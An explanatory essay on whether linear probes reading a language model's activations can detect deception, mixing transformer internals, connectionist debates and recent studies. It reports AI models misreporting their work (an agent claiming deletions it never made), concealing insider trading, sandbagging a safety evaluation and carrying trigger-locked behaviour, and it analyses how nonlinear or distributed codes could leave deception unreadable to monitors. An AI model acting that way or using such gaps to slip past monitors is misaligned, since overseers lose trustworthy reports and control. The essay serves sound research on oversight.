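# Can probe-based deception monitors catch reasoning that is recomputed rather than stored?

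## What a language model keeps from one word to the next, and what a probe reads

A deception probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a language model while the model is writing, and scores them for lying or deceptive intent. Researchers build these probes because text alone is weak evidence, since a model can reach a harmless-looking answer through a computation that isn't harmless. They usually look for strategic deception, which means trying to make someone believe something false in order to bring about an outcome. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested a probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, while the model concealed insider trading in one test and deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation in another. The probe separated honest from deceptive answers almost perfectly.

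Such a probe can only find a state that exists where and when it reads. A language model produces text one piece at a time, with a separate pass of computation for each piece, and nobody designed it to keep a plan between passes. It may form a dishonest plan early and draw on it later, or work the plan out again whenever a word depends on it. It may also spread the plan so thinly that no single reading shows it, or mislead people without anything inside it that deserves to be called a plan. Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing what a model carries forward from one word to the next and what a probe measures.

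### Following one token through the model

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) everyday jobs under various kinds of pressure, then compared each agent's report with the log of its actions. When told to clear out a Gmail account, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of queries, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads.

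Suppose that a transformer, the ordinary kind of language model, is writing that report and has got as far as "All eligible threads have been". The software has already split the user's request, the error message about the quota and the opening of the report into a single sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model must now produce the next token from a fixed vocabulary, which *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) puts at tens or hundreds of thousands of entries.

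Each token starts out as a list of numbers from a lookup table, with hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The list passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most of the models discussed here, and each layer reads the list and adds to its values. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Whatever a layer adds stays there for later layers to use unless one of them cancels it. The list at one layer for one token is an activation.

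A layer has two parts: a small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately, and attention, which moves information between positions. At the position of "been", an attention head multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix to get a query, q. Every position up to and including this one supplies a key, k, and a value, v, computed from its own residual stream in the same way. The head computes q·k/√d for each position, where d is the length of the key, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. It then multiplies the weighted sum of the values by another fixed matrix and adds the result to the stream at "been". If the query at "been" matches the keys at the quota error, this adds information about the error to the stream from which the model predicts the next word. Information only moves forward, so "been" cannot affect the earlier error message.

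After the last layer, the model multiplies the last position's vector by a matrix with one row for each vocabulary entry. This gives every possible next token a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then either draws a token at random from those probabilities or takes the most likely one (greedy decoding). If the token is "deleted", the software adds it to the end of the sequence, and the model begins again with the longer sequence.

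Later tokens don't change the keys and values at earlier positions, so the software saves these in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. *Cartridges* (2025) describes the usual routine, in which the model first fills the cache from the prompt in one go and then adds an entry with each token it generates.

### From activations to a verdict

A linear probe takes one activation, h, and computes a score:

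s = w·h + b

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant that shifts the scores up or down. The weights pick out a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far along that direction this activation lies. The detector only computes this score, so it takes very little compute to run and can detect only what a weighted sum of the numbers in h can distinguish.

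The probe's weights come from labelled examples. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) describe how they built theirs, using a method from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They placed each of 306 true statements after two different instructions, one telling the model it is an honest assistant and the other telling it that it is a deceptive one. They cut the last five words off each statement, so that it could still end truthfully or falsely, and read activations only from the truncated statement. They left out the instruction's activations because the instruction contains the word "honest" or "deceptive", and a probe could tell the two versions apart by detecting that word. Since the truncated statement is identical in both versions, any difference in its activations must come from the instruction's effect on how the model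 processes it.

Logistic regression then finds w and b. It converts each score s into a probability of deception, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b until p is near 1 for the deceptive examples and near 0 for the honest ones. A penalty on large weights discourages overfitting to chance patterns in the sample. A simpler method sets w to the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one.

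The probe scores every token, but the person running the monitor usually wants one verdict for a whole reply. Bajwa and Poesio compare three ways to produce one: reading only the last token, averaging all the token scores, and using an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) and *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also describe attention probes, while Zhang and colleagues take the highest score. The choice matters a good deal if the state being detected is brief.

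Two numbers measure how good the detector's verdicts are. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random deceptive case above a random honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The false positive rate is the share of honest cases the detector flags, which depends on the threshold the operator sets. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, their probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses, but they still judged it too weak for a robust defence.

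A probe with a high AUROC can still be a poor monitor. The probe that Zhang and colleagues fitted to detect false claims reached 0.979, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 7 of the 37 deceptive runs (18.9%). At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% it caught all of them. AUROC measures how often a detector scores a deceptive example above an honest one, but a strict threshold has to sit above nearly all the honest scores, so a few honest turns with high scores can push it above most of the lies. Zhang and colleagues also set the false positive rate per turn but counted catches per run, and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a 1% rate per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs of that length.

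A low probe score is also easy to misread, because the information may still be present. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game in which a model should report a secret bit, a 0 or a 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, with rewards until it lied to rivals every time, then fitted a probe for the true bit using only conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC was 0.006, which means that it ranked almost every pair backwards. With allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so the examples didn't determine which of the two the probe measured. Its low score was therefore not evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation read the true bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000. This second probe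 had about twice as many examples, and the prompt stated the bit outright, so the probe may have been reading a leftover copy of the input. Even so, the activations still contained the bit when the first probe failed to identify it.

### Saved on the hardware, or stored in the computation

Everything in a model's key-value cache is already implied by the text and the model's weights. The cache looks like the obvious place for a model to keep a plan because it is a kind of memory that grows as the conversation goes on. It is also large, taking up about 136 kilobytes per token in the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3.

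Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this directly in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*. They asked six models, with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters, to explain in simple terms why the sky is blue. Each model generated 30 tokens twice under greedy decoding, once with the cache and once without it. Without the cache, the software fed the entire text through the model again for every new token. Each model produced the same 30 tokens both times, but took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long without the cache.

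The test used only one prompt and 30 tokens, but its result hardly depends on the sample because it follows from the equations. Keys and values are fixed functions of the residual stream, which is a fixed function of the tokens. In practice, cached and uncached runs don't match exactly, because they add numbers in different orders and computers round after every addition. In an example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) compared 31,500 pairs of cached and uncached runs on school mathematics problems, using three models. With 16-bit numbers, the two texts diverged in every pair. With 32-bit numbers, no tokens differed. The differences therefore came from rounding, not from information in the cache that was missing from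 the text.

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares this situation to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they first entered the room. In each interval, they have time to read the board and add one word. They can carry work from one interval to the next only by writing it on the board.

In the run without a cache, the software recalculated the activations at every earlier token, and attention at the newest token used them exactly as it would have used saved copies. The experiment therefore does not show that a model keeps no plans and works everything out anew for each word. For the whiteboard analogy to fit a transformer, the person would have to rethink, on each return, every thought from every earlier visit in the same order, and be able to consult all of them before writing the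 next word. If something in the activations at the quota error amounted to "report success anyway", and the word "deleted" depended on it, that dependence would be present in both runs.

Whether a result is stored or recomputed depends here on how later tokens get it, not on the hardware. Suppose a model has an intermediate result, such as that its report will claim a deletion that never happened. The result is a stored state if the model writes it into the activations at one token and later tokens read it through attention. It is a recomputed state if a later token's layers derive it again from the text (the request, the error message) and the weights. If an experimenter erases only the result from the earlier token's activations, a word that depended on the stored copy will change, but a word that depended on a fresh derivation will not. A model may also do both, in which case erasing one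 copy may change very little.

Storage is also limited by which layers can read a stored result. Attention in each layer reads the other positions' streams as they enter that layer, so a result that first appears in layer 20 at one token is available to later tokens only from layer 21 upwards. Their lower layers can't use it unless the model has written it in the text.

It is hard to tell which of the two has happened, even in toy problems. Kudo and colleagues studied short chains of arithmetic and concluded that models compute the intermediate answers while writing out the working, not beforehand. A probe recovered the intermediate answer 50.5% of the time before the working began and 95 to 100% of the time within it. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) re-tested this by swapping internal states between problems. It also found no evidence that the answer was present earlier, but its method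 could not settle whether the answer was present at the positions before the working.

However such cases turn out, the residual streams at every layer contain everything that the rest of the computation depends on. Qasim and colleagues made this point with a second experiment. They ran one model on a question about the language spoken in France, replaced its residual streams at a single layer with those from a question about the capital of Australia, and let it continue. The model answered "Canberra" whichever layer they chose. A deception monitor depends on whether the part that concerns deception is in a readable form when the model selects a misleading word.

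### Four ways the inside of a lie might look

A probe is most likely to work when the model stores an explicit representation, which is an identifiable internal pattern that stands for something and that other parts of the system use. In the Gmail example, the model would form a pattern for "claim success" somewhere around the quota error and use it when writing the report. A suitable probe should then fire before the false sentence appears, leaving time to intervene. An auditor could also find the pattern afterwards at the token where the model stored it, and removing it there should make the report honest, or at least different.

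The model might instead form the same explicit pattern only when a word depends on it, and form it again from the text the next time. Recomputing the pattern does not by itself hide it from a probe. While the pattern is influencing the choice of a word, it is an activation at some layer of some token, and a probe that reads that layer and token can detect it as easily as a stored state. The AgentDecept result is evidence that a model can rebuild a readable signal from text alone. Zhang and colleagues had no access to the internals of Gemini, which wrote the misleading reports, so they replayed its transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that. GLM had made none of the decisions and had only the text, yet the probe on its activations still reached the AUROC of 0.979. The probe may have detected the mismatch between the report and the log rather than Gemini's reasons for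 writing the report.

A probe can detect a brief state only at the tokens where it occurs. If a probe scores 10 on the one token that matters in a 400-token report and 0 on all the others, the average is 0.025, and a monitor that relies on averages will miss it. Taking the maximum would catch it, but would also pick up the highest stray score in every honest report. If the state is brief, scores should peak for a short time at the words on which the lie depends, and stay low before and between those peaks. Erasing the pattern at an earlier token should have no effect on a later peak.

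A model can also hold and use a state that no linear probe can read at any one place. In Jayabahu's game, for example, suppose a model's activations held only whether the speaker is a rival and which answer the game calls for. Together these two facts determine the true bit, which equals the answer if the speaker is an ally and is the opposite if the speaker is a rival. But no weighted sum of the two facts gives the bit, because the score would have to rise with the answer for an ally and fall with it for a rival. This is only a possibility, since the models Jayabahu tested did carry the bit in linear form. The pieces might also lie at different tokens, so that a probe reading one token at a time would miss the pattern. In such cases, linear probes should do no better than chance at any layer or token, while a more flexible classifier, or one that reads several places together, should succeed.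 By contrast, a weighted sum can often read a state that many numbers jointly represent at one place.

Finally, the deception might be tacit, a regularity in the model's behavior that no single internal pattern represents. A model could write "deleted" after "All eligible threads have been" largely because reports of finished tasks usually describe success. It might make another false statement because of a cue in the prompt, without any reasoning about what the reader will believe. Both statements would have causes inside the model, but those causes may have nothing in common, in which case there is no shared direction for w to point along. A probe could still do well on the kind of deception in its training examples by using incidental features of that kind. Its performance should fall towards 0.5 on other kinds, and reading more layers or more tokens would not help.

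*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that a single universal probe improved detection by only 0.032 in AUROC, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception, with hindsight, improved it by 0.108. Tacit deception would produce roughly this pattern, but so would a model that has several explicit states, one for each kind of lie, each of which could have its own probe.

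## Localist and distributed representation

From the 1980s onward, psychologists and philosophers argued over a similar question, whether a network represents each thing in its own separate place. They often used networks small enough to print in full. On the localist view, one unit (an artificial neuron, or one number in an activation) stands for one thing. On the distributed view, many units together stand for a thing, and each unit takes part in representing many things. If a dishonest plan had a localist code, a monitor could watch a single number, but a distributed code might leave a deception probe with nothing specific to watch.

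### One unit for each thing

The extreme localist idea is the grandmother cell, a neuron that fires only when a person recognizes their grandmother. In 2005 Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported human neurons that behaved much like this, and Collins and Jin used those recordings to defend the idea in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*. The usual objection is that such cells can represent too few things. If each of 100 cells stands for one thing, the cells can distinguish 100 things, but 100 on-off cells used in combination can distinguish 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Collins and Jin accept this objection for the cells that represent incoming sights and sounds, which have to cover anything a person might meet. Memory only has to cover what the person has already met, and there they calculate that one cell per memory can be as efficient as any other scheme. On their account,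 grandmother cells need input from a distributed code.

*Connectionist modelling in psychology* (Page, 2000), the psychologist Mike Page's manifesto for localist models, allows the same combination. It defines a localist model as one that contains localist representations, whether or not it also contains distributed ones. A model of face recognition, for example, is localist only if every familiar face has at least one unit that responds to it more strongly than to anything else. That unit may still respond weakly to other faces.

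Those weak responses affect what we can infer from recordings. Abbott, Rolls and Tovee recorded from 14 cells in monkeys looking at faces, and found that the number of faces they could distinguish from the recordings grew exponentially with the number of cells. They concluded that the code was distributed. Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices, and complementary-learning systems*, replied that localist cells would give the same result. A cell for his great-aunt would respond somewhat to his similar-looking grandmother and hardly at all to a burly wrestler, so its activity would help distinguish the grandmother from the wrestler although it stands for neither. Page then simulated a localist network and reproduced the monkey result. By the same reasoning, a probe's success at detecting deception from thousands of numbers is no evidence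 about whether one of those numbers stands for deception.

Jeffrey Bowers, another defender of localist codes, looked for them in networks not designed to have them. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) trained networks to sort 500 strings of bits into ten classes. They then searched the hidden layer, which lies between input and output, for units whose activations for one class never overlapped with those for the other nine. Such units usually made up between 0 and 10% of the layer. The average network had about 18 of them, and about 74 when training randomly switched off 90% of the hidden units. Very few appeared when the output had one unit per class. Selective units can therefore arise without being designed, but a monitor could not depend on there being one for the thing it is meant to detect.

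Plaut and McClelland (2000), in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, had already argued that modellers should let learning determine the form of a network's representations. In their experience, networks develop dense, overlapping codes when similar inputs call for similar outputs, as in reading English words aloud, and sparser codes when the pairing is arbitrary, as in naming faces. In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, a later reply to Bowers, they added that a code is localist or distributed only relative to some set of things. In a network that recognizes words from their letters, a unit for the letter "t" is localist for letters but distributed for words, since many words activate it and each word activates several such units.

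They also questioned how anyone could show that a cell stands for one thing. In one study they discuss, a single neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one face out of 27, but nobody could know how it would have responded to other faces. Deception probes face both difficulties. A direction that separates every tested lie from every tested honest reply may track something broader or narrower than lying. If a model had a separate pattern for each kind of lie, its code would be localist for those kinds but distributed for deception in general.

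### Patterns that exist only while they are active

The standard statement of the distributed view is *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), the third chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing*. In that book, Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) and their research group set out a theory of the mind as a network of simple units. A conventional computer stores each item at an address and retrieves it by going to that address. In the networks Hinton and colleagues describe, different items are different patterns of activity over the same units. A cue that supplies part of a pattern activates some of the units, and the connections between units then fill in the rest.

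On page 80 they conclude that "patterns which are not active do not exist anywhere." Only the connection strengths last, and these can re-create a pattern when a suitable cue arrives. Learning a new item changes a very large number of these strengths very slightly, and each strength helps to re-create many patterns, so the memory of one item cannot be traced to a particular place.

The same arrangement makes such networks generalize. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, this changes the effects of every pattern similar to the one for chimpanzees, including the one for gorillas. The arrangement also makes remembering less distinct from guessing, because a pattern the network has held before and a plausible composite of several others can be equally stable.

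This claim is about the relation between weights and activity, and it applies only partly to language models. Training fixes a model's weights, but the tendencies they encode produce activity only when some text triggers them. A probe reads activity, so it cannot find a tendency that exists only in the weights. If a model tends to lie about failed jobs, a probe may find no trace of the tendency while a job is going well. But in the networks of 1986, a new pattern replaced the old one on the same units, whereas a transformer processing later tokens can still read the activations at earlier ones. We therefore can't conclude from the slogan "re-created, not stored" whether a language model stores a plan or recomputes it.

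Hinton and colleagues thought that separate modules would handle very different kinds of thing, such as mental images and sentence structures, and that each module would use distributed patterns internally. They called this arrangement "local at a global scale but global at a local scale." A probe can be used on a network arranged this way because it reads many units at once at a chosen layer.

### A network with sixteen propositions and no place for any of them

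In 1990 the philosophers Ramsey, Stich and Garon turned the distributed view into an argument that beliefs, as people ordinarily think of them, might not exist. In everyday psychology, beliefs are separate states that have meanings and cause behavior. Because they are separate, a person can lose one and keep the rest, as when Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. It also makes sense to ask which belief caused someone to act or draw a conclusion. For example, if a butler says that he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back, Inspector Clouseau may conclude that he is lying, because Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs. He may have reasoned from the hotel, the train or both, and people ordinarily assume that one of these explanations is true. Anyone who asks whether a false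 report came from an intention to mislead or from an honest mistake makes the same assumption.

Ramsey and colleagues then built a network for which they argued such questions have no answer. Network A had 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. The inputs encoded one of 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur." Each hidden unit took a weighted sum of the inputs, and the output unit took a weighted sum of the hidden units. They trained the network with backpropagation, which adjusts every weight to reduce the error in the output, until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales," which were not in its training set.

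No part of Network A represents the proposition that dogs have fur. Many weights and hidden units contribute to each answer, and each weight contributes to the answers on many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one proposition helped produce a given answer.

Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B in the same way as Network A, but on 17 propositions instead of 16. The two networks' weights differed in many places, and no single difference corresponded to the added proposition, as an extra entry would in a database. Both networks encode that dogs have fur, as would any number of others trained on slightly different lists. Ramsey and colleagues argue that these networks share no feature, in terms of units and weights, that distinguishes them from networks without that belief. There is therefore no particular reason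 to expect a probe fitted to one network's activations to work on another's, even if both networks have learned the same facts.

Critics replied that the network might have a separate code for each belief that was hard to see. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but left the critics to find it. Others proposed that the belief was the pattern of activity. "Dogs have fur" produces the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 on the four hidden units, and no other proposition produces the same point in that four-dimensional space. Ramsey and colleagues answered that people hold beliefs for years without using them, while a network has only one pattern at a time and only while the input is present. They added that if the belief is instead a disposition to produce the pattern, all the network's dispositions depend on the same weights, so nobody can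 say that one was active while another was not.

The answer about duration may work against a theory of belief, but it is not a problem for a monitor, which only has to detect a pattern while that pattern is shaping a sentence. The answer about dispositions is a bigger problem because it describes a tendency that no separable part produces, which is close to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit representation.

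Both answers depend on the inference that if no separate part of a network represents a proposition, the representation causes nothing. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, rejects this inference because it holds only if separate parts are the only possible causes. She compares the gene for sickle cell anemia, which has a distinct role in genetics although the chemical structures that make it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry. She also reports that Forster and Saidel described a simple network in which a single representation could be added or deleted even though it was spread over the network.

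Network A's representation of truth is distributed but easy to read. Its output unit computes a weighted sum of the four hidden activations, as a linear probe does. Since the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one, that weighted sum separates true from false with an AUROC of 1 on the training list. Truth is therefore represented by a direction across the four hidden units rather than by any single unit. The direction picks out what all the true propositions share, not the specific belief about dogs. That may be all a monitor needs, since a deception probe is also meant to detect what many different lies have in common, and researchers have reported such directions in language models.

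### A code in which every unit carries everything

The arithmetic is easy to follow with four units and two features. Let a be the strength of a pattern for claiming success, and b the strength of a pattern for formal writing. Suppose that the activation is

h = a·(1, 1, 1, 1)/2 + b·(1, −1, 1, −1)/2

If a = 3 and b = 1, then h = (2, 1, 2, 1). Every unit depends on both features, and neither can be read from a single unit. The first unit holds (a + b)/2, so it would also be 2 if a were 1 and b were 3.

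A probe with weights (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 gives (2 + 1 + 2 + 1)/2 = 3, which is a. A probe with weights (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 gives (2 − 1 + 2 − 1)/2 = 1, which is b. This works for any values of a and b because each direction has length 1 and the two are perpendicular, since their entrywise products sum to (1 − 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.

An experimenter can also remove one feature without changing the other. Subtracting 3·(1, 1, 1, 1)/2 from h leaves (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), in which a is 0 and b is still 1. Switching off the first unit instead changes both features, because it leaves (0, 1, 2, 1), for which the same two probes give a = 2 and b = 0. The features are separate as directions even though they share every unit, which is the possibility that critics of Ramsey and colleagues needed.

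In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested whether trained networks are organized in this way. They borrowed a standard from neuroscience called double dissociation, in which damaging one part of a system impairs one function and spares another, and damaging a different part does the reverse. They trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on 11 tasks and compared two tasks that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two overlapping stimuli was stronger.

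In networks with tanh units, switching off sets of units produced no double dissociation (a score of 0.00), and searching for a better assignment of units to tasks raised the score only to 0.08. When Saha and colleagues rotated the activation space and then switched off directions instead of units, the score rose to 0.37. It reached 0.47 with a more general linear map, which allows directions that aren't perpendicular. Networks with softplus units scored 0.59 when units were switched off and 0.73 after rotation. Anyone who had examined the tanh networks one unit at a time would have wrongly concluded that the two computations could not be separated.

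Saha and colleagues also separated syntax from meaning in language models. They checked whether sentences with the same meaning or the same grammar lay close together in the relevant directions, which is weaker evidence than removing a direction and watching a task fail. They also note that a distributed code need not contain separable directions for different computations. Their results make it reasonable to look for a deception direction even where no unit is selective for deception, but do not guarantee that one exists.

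### More features than dimensions

With four units, at most four directions can be perpendicular to each other. There is now ample evidence that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular, so some of them overlap.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the problem by fitting three colors into two dimensions. Red is (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2). A dark red with one third of full red and no green or blue is represented as (1/3, 0). A salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue is also represented as (1/3, 0), because the green and blue cancel two thirds of the red. No probe could tell these two apart. Superposition works when few features are active at once. In this example, if at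 most two of the three colors are ever present together, each point represents only one combination of colors.

How few depends on the overlap between directions, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. With n features in d dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

√((n − d)/(d(n − 1)))

For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this is about 1/64. Suppose no overlap is larger than that and k features are active at strength 1. A probe along one feature's direction picks up at most 1/64 from each of the others. Its score is at least 1 − (k − 1)/64 if its own feature is active and at most k/64 if it isn't. The two ranges are separate when k is at most 32.

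That guarantee covers even the worst combination of active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, for the most evenly spaced directions, the safe number of active features grows in proportion to √d. When the active features are chosen at random, positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel, and the safe number can grow in proportion to d/log n. Ignoring constant factors, that would be about 300 features in this example.

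Superposition adds noise to a deception probe's scores. An honest reply could score high because it happens to activate many features that overlap with the deception direction. The theory assumes, however, that each feature has a direction. It shows how well a linear probe can read features in superposition, but not whether deception is one of them.

### Codes that a linear probe cannot read

A linear probe can still read a feature that is spread over many units, and superposition only adds noise to the reading as long as few features are active. A nonlinear code can hide a feature from a linear probe completely. Suppose features a and b are each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common, and the probe has to detect their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. If the activation carries only a and b, each along its own direction, then any linear probe's score has the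 form αa + βb + c for some numbers α, β and c.

| a | b | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | c |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | α + β + c |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | α + c |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | β + c |

AUROC compares each case labelled 1 with each case labelled 0. The score α + c exceeds c only if α is positive, and β + c exceeds α + β + c only if α is negative. So one of these comparisons succeeds and the other fails, or both are ties if α is 0. The other two comparisons depend on β in the same way. Counting each tie as half a success, the probe scores two out of four whatever its weights, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

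The values of a and b together determine the label, which always equals a + b − 2ab. A probe that also received the product ab would have an AUROC of 1.

A score with an AUROC of 0.5 can still be useful at some thresholds. With α = β = 1 and c = 0, a threshold of 0.5 flags both cases labelled 1 and one of the two labelled 0, so it classifies three of the four cases correctly. If an operator raises the threshold to 1.5 to reduce false alarms, the score flags only the case where both features are present, which is a false alarm because its label is 0.

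The true bit in Jayabahu's game of allies and rivals is a label of this kind, yet the models also represented it linearly. A linear representation is often useful because other layers can use it. If a later layer writes the exclusive-or along a separate direction, a linear probe can read it after that layer but not at an earlier one.

Spreading information over token positions causes a similar problem, because a probe usually scores one token at a time. Suppose that a is present only at one token and b only at another, and that the label is 1 when both are 1. A probe that sees only a has an AUROC of 0.83. Adding the scores from the two tokens raises it to 1, so averaging over a reply can solve the problem in this case. If the label is the exclusive-or of a and b, either token alone gives 0.5, and so does adding the scores, because the result is still a weighted sum of a and b. Taking the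 higher of the two scores gives at most 0.75. Reading the label reliably requires either a nonlinear classifier that sees both tokens or a linear probe at a later token where the model has already combined a and b nonlinearly.

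## The case that deception leaves a readable state

Researchers who build probes expect deception to have a simple representation, although models could hide it in nonlinear codes. They argue that deliberate deception requires a model to keep track of more than an honest mistake does. A model that misreports a failed job because it misread the log needs only one account of the job, whereas a model that misreports it deliberately has to work out what happened, say something else, and keep its later statements consistent with the false version. Researchers at Anthropic suggested in 2024 that a model acting deceptively may find it very hard to avoid "thinking" about deception, so its activations might reveal the deception.

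If a model answers a question truthfully after one instruction and falsely after another, the activations that produce the answer must differ between the two cases. But the difference could be specific to that question and that instruction. For a monitor to work, the difference must occur at the tokens the probe reads and in a form that a weighted sum can detect. It must also be similar enough across the deceptions that matter for a probe trained on some of them to work on the rest.

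There is some reason to expect deception to leave a readable state. Attention and feed-forward networks both begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so later layers can easily use information that lies along a direction. A model that keeps up a lie needs the same information repeatedly to choose its words, avoid contradicting itself and answer follow-up questions. Using one direction for all these purposes would be efficient. This argument applies equally whether the model stores the information or recomputes it at each important word.

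### What a model knows while it answers falsely

The argument assumes that a model giving a false answer still represents the true one. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) tested this by adapting the Concealed Information Test from police work, in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger bodily response to the one the suspect recognizes. Dingeto gave models multiple-choice questions and read the activation at the last token of each option. To find a direction, Dingeto took the questions a model answered correctly when it had no reason to hide anything, subtracted the average activation for the wrong options from the activation for the right one, and averaged the differences. On a new question, the option whose activation lies furthest along that direction is the one the model seems to recognize.

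Dingeto then told eight models from five families to give answers they knew were wrong. The method picked out the concealed answer with 70 to 87% accuracy, compared with 28 to 40% on questions the models could not answer, where guessing would give 25%. It also worked on a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to give wrong answers unless the prompt contained a trigger, with 85% accuracy, compared with 30% on questions the model could not answer. When Dingeto instead used a training method meant to erase the knowledge, accuracy fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never been able to answer. The method is therefore unlikely to be just picking the most plausible-looking option.

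An experiment with only two answer options would have been misleading. The true answer is then always the opposite of the lie, so a probe can seem to read the model's belief when it is only reversing the model's output. Dingeto's two-option probe scored 0.985, but it fell to chance when Dingeto trained it on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones. The method with more options passed the same test.

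Dingeto's result is stronger in one respect than the one from Jayabahu's game of allies and rivals. Dingeto's prompts listed the options without marking the right one, so the model had to rely on its own knowledge. Jayabahu's prompt stated the true bit, and when models had to infer it, none deceived reliably.

However, it was readable only in some places. In Gemma-2-9B, accuracy was close to the level for unknown questions in the early layers, rose to 85% at layer 24, and fell back towards that level near the output. At the first token of each option, it was only 53%. A monitor that read only the final layer would have missed most of the signal.

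The method also detects knowledge, not deception, since an honest model recognizes the right answer too. To flag a lie, Dingeto compares the score of the option the model seems to recognize with the score of the option it gave, and treats a large gap as a sign of concealment. This comparison takes place outside the model, so it would work even if the model had no internal representation that it was lying. It distinguished concealed answers from ignorant ones with an AUROC of 0.718 on the model trained with a trigger, and 0.892 on another group's model that needed a password to answer properly. However, it requires a list of candidate answers and would miss a model that misleads people with true statements.

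### Training on simple lies and testing on strategic ones

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked for deceptive intent itself. They trained probes on two sets of examples. In the first, they used the paired honest and deceptive instructions described earlier, followed by true statements that they inserted as the model's reply. Natarajan and colleagues quote the deceptive instruction as "Pretend you are a deceptive person making statements about the world." The second set was responses to simple role-playing scenarios.

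The probes were tested on replies that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote itself. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes the insider-trading test, in which the model plays a trading bot called Alpha and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information, giving it a chance to lie. In the sandbagging test, the model deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. The role-play test puts it in fictional situations that encourage deception.

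The best evidence for a readable state is the probe's performance on these tests, where it achieved AUROCs of 0.96 or more and caught 95 to 99% of deceptive replies. Unfinished sentences about blue whales have little in common with a trader's denial, so shared vocabulary can't easily explain why the same direction works on both. The most likely common factor is something about being deceptive, or about playing a deceptive character.

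Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues nevertheless judged the probe insufficient as a robust defence. In their checks, it sometimes fired on plainly honest replies. It also fired far less on ordinary chat than on honest replies in the deception tests, so it may partly detect text about deception. Because they set the 1% false positive rate on ordinary chat, an operator who used the probe to monitor trading bots could expect more than 1% false alarms. A trading bot that truthfully denies using inside information is likely to score higher than a chatbot that suggests a recipe.

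The researchers also gave the transcripts to GPT-4o and asked whether Llama had been deceptive. GPT-4o did about as well as the probe, although they had put more work into refining the probe. The deception in these tests was therefore mostly visible in the text, so the tests can't show that the probe would catch deception that a reader would miss.

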